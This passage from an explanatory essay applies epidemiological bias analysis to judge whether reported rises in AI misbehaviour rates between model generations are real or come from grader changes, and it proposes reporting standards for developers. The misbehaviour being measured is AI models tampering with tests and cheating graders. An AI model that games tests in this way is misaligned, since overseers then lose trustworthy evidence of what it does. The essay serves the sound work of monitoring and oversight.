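A gap between 2% and 20% is much harder to explain by a change of grader. The old grader's lower sensitivity could produce it on its own only if that grader caught at most a tenth of the misbehaviour. False alarms could produce it on their own only if the new grader wrongly flagged at least 18% of clean transcripts. At least nine in ten of its flags would then be wrong, and anyone who read a handful of the flagged transcripts would notice.

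Some changes in measurement could still produce a tenfold gap:

- The old definition covered only successful cheating, and the new one covers any written mention of a grader.
- The old figure counted turns and the new one counts episodes. If 2% of turns are bad, independently of one another, about 20% of 11-turn episodes contain at least one.
- The old figure counted flags after reviewers had thrown out nine in ten of them, and the new one counts flags before review.

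A reader can often check from the two system cards whether the definition, unit and review stage match. If they do, a tenfold gap probably reflects a real difference in what the models did, although a very different task mix could still be responsible.

The same result from VanderWeele and Li gives a minimum for the true change: the ratio of the flagged rates divided by the largest factor by which sensitivity or the false-positive rate could plausibly have grown. If neither more than doubled, a tenfold rise in the flagged rate means misbehaviour became at least five times as common. For a rise from 0.06% to 0.10%, the minimum under the same assumption is 0.83, which is below 1, so the figures don't establish any rise in misbehaviour.

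### Quantitative bias analysis

Epidemiologists call this kind of calculation quantitative bias analysis. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of it. A tipping point analysis finds how large an error would overturn a conclusion. A multidimensional analysis uses several plausible values for each error rate and calculates a corrected result for every combination. A probabilistic analysis gives each error rate a probability distribution and draws from it many times.

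According to *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, bias analysis is most valuable when a study has a narrow confidence interval and only a few likely sources of systematic error. The rate of flagged transcripts in a set of half a million fits that description well.

The error rates have to come from another source, such as validation studies or expert judgement, but the two figures do rule out some values. If a grader flags bad transcripts at least as readily as clean ones, its false-positive rate can't be higher than the share of all transcripts it flags, so the old grader's false-positive rate can be at most 0.06%.

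*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* applies the method to a comparison between two periods. Ignaz Semmelweis introduced hand washing with chlorine at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847. He wanted to measure deaths from puerperal sepsis, an infection after childbirth, but he counted all deaths among the mothers, so his figures included some false positives. The measured death rate fell by 8.0 percentage points. The reanalysis used false-positive rates from 0% to 30% in each period. Rates above 9% were impossible because they implied a negative number of sepsis deaths. The remaining rates gave results from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0. The result differed greatly from the measured fall only when the false-positive rate differed between the periods.

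The same steps work for the two flagged rates.

1. Choose plausible ranges. Suppose tests of similar graders suggest a sensitivity between 60% and 90% and a false-positive rate between 0.01% and 0.05%.
2. Decide how far the error rates could differ between the two measurements.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to both flagged rates for every allowed combination.
4. Subtract the old true rate from the new one each time, and see whether the results include zero.

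| Assumption about the error rates | True difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Identical for both models | +0.044 to +0.067 |
| Sensitivity differs by at most 10 points and the false-positive rate by at most 0.02 | +0.015 to +0.107 |
| Each can be anywhere in its range | −0.028 to +0.139 |

The −0.028, for example, comes from the least favourable combination. The old model's true rate is 0.083% if sensitivity is 60% and the false-positive rate is 0.01%, and the new model's is 0.056% if they are 90% and 0.05%.

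The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how similar the two measurements were. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) advises against letting related error rates vary independently. If the same instrument measured both groups, a high sensitivity in one usually means a high sensitivity in the other, and ignoring this produces unlikely combinations. However, *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) considers it most defensible to assume by default that the groups' error rates differ, because validation studies are usually too small to show that they are equal. The middle assumption is a reasonable start when one grader was used on both models, but the widest range is safer when the developer has replaced the grader.

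These ranges leave out sampling error. With 2 million independent transcripts per model, including it would lower the bottom of the middle range from 0.015 to about 0.008 points, which would still be a rise in misbehaviour. With 500,000 transcripts per model, the bottom of that range would reach zero.

When several things have changed, the reader has to consider them together. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* warns that analysing biases one at a time can mislead, because it treats each as if it acted alone. Suppose a new grader could have raised the flagged rate by up to 30%, and a new task mix by up to another 30%. Neither change alone could explain a 67% rise, but together they could have raised the rate by up to 69% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69).

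Lash, Fox and colleagues recommend correcting for biases in the reverse of the order they arose. A developer chooses the tasks before the grader sees any transcripts, so anyone with enough data should first correct for the grader's errors within each kind of task, then standardise the task mix.

### Four verdicts

This analysis and the list of what changed lead to one of four verdicts. The last column applies each verdict to 0.06% and 0.10%, assuming no changes other than those listed there. The first three verdicts also require a gap larger than sampling error could explain.

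| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable as reported | Nothing on the list changed, and human labels from each model show similar error rates | The same grader scored both models on the same tasks. Misbehaviour rose. |
| Comparable after correction | Something changed, but the developer published the figures needed to undo it | The new grader gives the old transcripts 0.08%. The flagged rate rose by 0.02 points, half the published gap. |
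| Direction known but not size | Every plausible value of what is unknown gives the same direction | The developer added human review, which only removed flags, and the rate still rose. Misbehaviour rose by an unknown amount. |
| Not interpretable | Plausible values allow both a rise and a fall, or nobody can say what is plausible | The developer replaced the grader and re-scored nothing. The figures support no claim about behaviour. |

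The conclusion depends on whether a change raises or lowers the measured rate. If the developer had dropped human review instead of adding it, that alone could have produced the rise, and readers could not interpret the same two figures without knowing how many flags the reviewers had been rejecting.

Labelling a comparison "not interpretable" does not invalidate the figures for each model. If reviewers confirmed 400 of the new model's flags, those 400 cases happened, regardless of what the old model did.

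### Using the standard to dismiss bad figures

A rise of 0.04 points in a false-positive rate is nearly always conceivable, so a developer could use this reasoning to dismiss every unwelcome figure as a grading artefact. Epidemiologists have a similar worry. In *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021) say they think most misuse of bias analysis is unintentional, but that some could be meant to mislead. They examined three weak examples, without attributing motives, and found that common faults were an unclear model of the error, badly chosen values and little effort to explore the full range of uncertainty. Publishing the assumed ranges and the reasons for them makes such faults easier to spot.

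The best protection is to apply the same test to falls as to rises. A developer that calls a rise from 0.06% to 0.10% uninterpretable because the grader changed can't present a later fall from 0.10% to 0.06% as progress if the grader has changed again. Lash, Fox and colleagues similarly advise including every bias that could matter, whichever direction it is likely to push the result.

The widest range in the worked case includes no change, but it also extends to a more than 13-fold rise in the true rate, from 0.011% to 0.150%. A developer that cites this range to argue that behaviour may not have changed should also report that it may have become much worse.

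Researchers have also used bias analysis to refute dismissals of a finding. When critics suggested that a genetic factor might explain the association between smoking and lung cancer, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that the factor would have to be associated with both smoking and lung cancer at least as strongly as the two were with each other. A developer that attributes a rise from 2% to 20% to its grader would similarly need to show that the grader's effect could be large enough to explain the rise.

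Bias analysis can leave a weaker association in doubt. Lash, Fox and colleagues describe more than a dozen studies in which childhood leukaemia was about 1.7 times as common among children exposed to stronger electromagnetic fields at home, almost the same ratio as 0.10% to 0.06%. The conventional interval ran from 1.3 to 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. A bias analysis showed that credible intervals could easily include both no effect and very large effects. Lash, Fox and colleagues conclude that the studies deserved less weight in deciding on those measures, but that such a result can justify collecting better evidence.

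An outside reader often can't collect that evidence, but the developer usually can, so the developer should have to investigate an unexplained rise. If it blames the grader, it can test that claim. With 500,000 transcripts per model, the flags rose from 300 to 500. If extra false alarms explain the whole rise, at least 200 of the new model's 500 flags are wrong. Reading all 500 would take about 42 hours at five minutes each, and if reviewers confirmed 450 of them, false alarms could not explain the whole rise. If better sensitivity explains the rise, the new grader should flag about 500 of the old model's transcripts instead of 300.

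The developer should also name the change it thinks caused the gap. In the Semmelweis case, a large enough difference in false positives between the two periods could have produced the whole fall in deaths, but the reanalysis found no evidence of one. The possibility of an error is a reason to look for it, and until someone has looked, it would be unwise to relax safeguards on the assumption that the rise isn't real.

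### What a report should publish

Proposed reporting standards cover part of what a reader needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, reports should give the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, describe any modifications and the grading process, and state whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or other automatic graders. But the checklist has no item on whether the grader has changed since the previous model's report.

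*Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. It asks which choices of dataset, prompt, scoring and settings make a comparison between models fair, and how uncertainty affects the comparison. For claims about trends, it asks what they assume and what would show them to be wrong.

Anyone publishing a score also needs to identify exactly which model it describes. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small open models on fixed sets of questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with the 2.2 points expected from chance under a simple statistical model, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. They recommend reporting the exact checkpoint and evaluation date with every score.

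For misbehaviour rates, a developer should publish:

- the number of transcripts and flags, in total and for each kind of task
- the number of flags before and after human review
- the definition, the unit and the rule for choosing transcripts
- the exact versions of the model and the grader, with the date of each measurement
- whether each item on the list of possible changes is the same as in the previous report, different or unknown
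- for each model separately, how many transcripts people labelled as bad and as clean, how they chose them, and how many of each the grader flagged
- if the grader changed, the flagged rates from both graders on both models' transcripts

The labels let readers replace assumed error rates with measured ones. Some details, such as the prompt of a grader that a developer also uses to catch misuse, may be too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that party in the report.

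The developer should also state its verdict next to the figures. For a comparable gap, it could write:

> The flagged rate for tampering with tests rose from 0.06% (300 of 500,000 episodes) to 0.10% (500 of 500,000), an increase of 0.04 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05). The same grader scored both models on the same tasks, with similar error rates on both models, so we attribute the increase to the new model's behaviour.

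For a gap that nobody can interpret, it could write:

> The flagged rate was 0.06% for the old model and 0.10% for the new one. We replaced the grader in between and have not re-scored the old transcripts, so we cannot tell from these figures whether tampering became more common, became less common or stayed the same.
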